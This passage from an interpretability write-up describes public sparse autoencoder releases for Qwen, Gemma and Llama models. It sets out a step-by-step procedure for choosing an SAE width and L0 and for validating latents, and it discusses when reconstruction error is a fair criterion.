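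*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven Qwen models, again at fixed L0 values. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds JumpReLU SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. These SAEs were trained on public data so that others can reproduce them. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* has BatchTopK Matryoshka SAEs for three Gemma models. The team trained them with leftover computing time and says it did not tune the settings aggressively.

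For the four selected layers of each model, McDougall and colleagues also released SAEs trained with additional random seeds at one combination of width and L0. A researcher who finds an interesting latent at that width and L0 can check whether it also appears in another run.

### A selection procedure

The steps below are for someone who wants to read individual latents as concepts. They differ in how well the evidence supports them.

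1. Train each design at several L0 values, find the elbow of $c_{\text{dec}}$, and choose an L0 at or slightly above it. Theorem F.2 proves that too tight a limit on active latents pulls a simple SAE away from perpendicular true features. Synthetic experiments support using the elbow and erring on the high side. Treating the elbow as the right L0 on a language model is a judgement, backed by sparse probing on two models.
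2. Repeat the search for every width and design, and compare each candidate at its own elbow instead of at a common L0. Synthetic evidence supports this for width. For designs it is a judgement.
3. Compare the candidates by sparse probing on the larger collection of datasets, and disregard differences below about 0.01 between single runs. Synthetic evidence supports sparse probing as a guide to directions. Adding RAVEL to catch a faulty decoder is a judgement, because Chanin could not test it on synthetic data.
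4. Check separately whether the latents for general concepts stay silent when a more specific latent fires. Synthetic evidence supports this step, since absorption barely changes average scores.
5. Train the chosen SAE with at least two seeds and set aside latents without a close match. The angle argument proves that two latents far apart can't both be accurate versions of one feature. Trusting the latents that do recur is a judgement.
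6. Before relying on a latent, change its activation in the language model and see whether the output changes as its description predicts. This is also a judgement, based on the view that a true feature is one the network uses.

People using a public suite can't fully do the first two steps, but they can compare the available L0 values and prefer suites with several seeds.

Reconstruction is still a fair criterion when the SAE will be used to reconstruct activations, for instance to store them compactly or replace them inside the model. It is also suitable for choosing between training settings, such as learning rates or ways of reviving silent latents, if the design, width and L0 stay the same and L0 is not below the elbow. Differences in error then mostly reflect how well training worked, and mean squared error is the least noisy measure of this in the audit. Below the elbow, one SAE may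 have lower error than another of the same design because it mixes correlated features more effectively.

A large deficit in reconstruction is a useful warning in any comparison, as it was for the SAEs with frozen decoders.

Near-perfect reconstruction with few active latents is strong evidence of recovery if features occur in varied combinations and the latents overlap little. Public SAEs reconstruct far less accurately than this. For example, the *Llama Scope* SAEs in the table above leave 32% to 42% of the variance unexplained.
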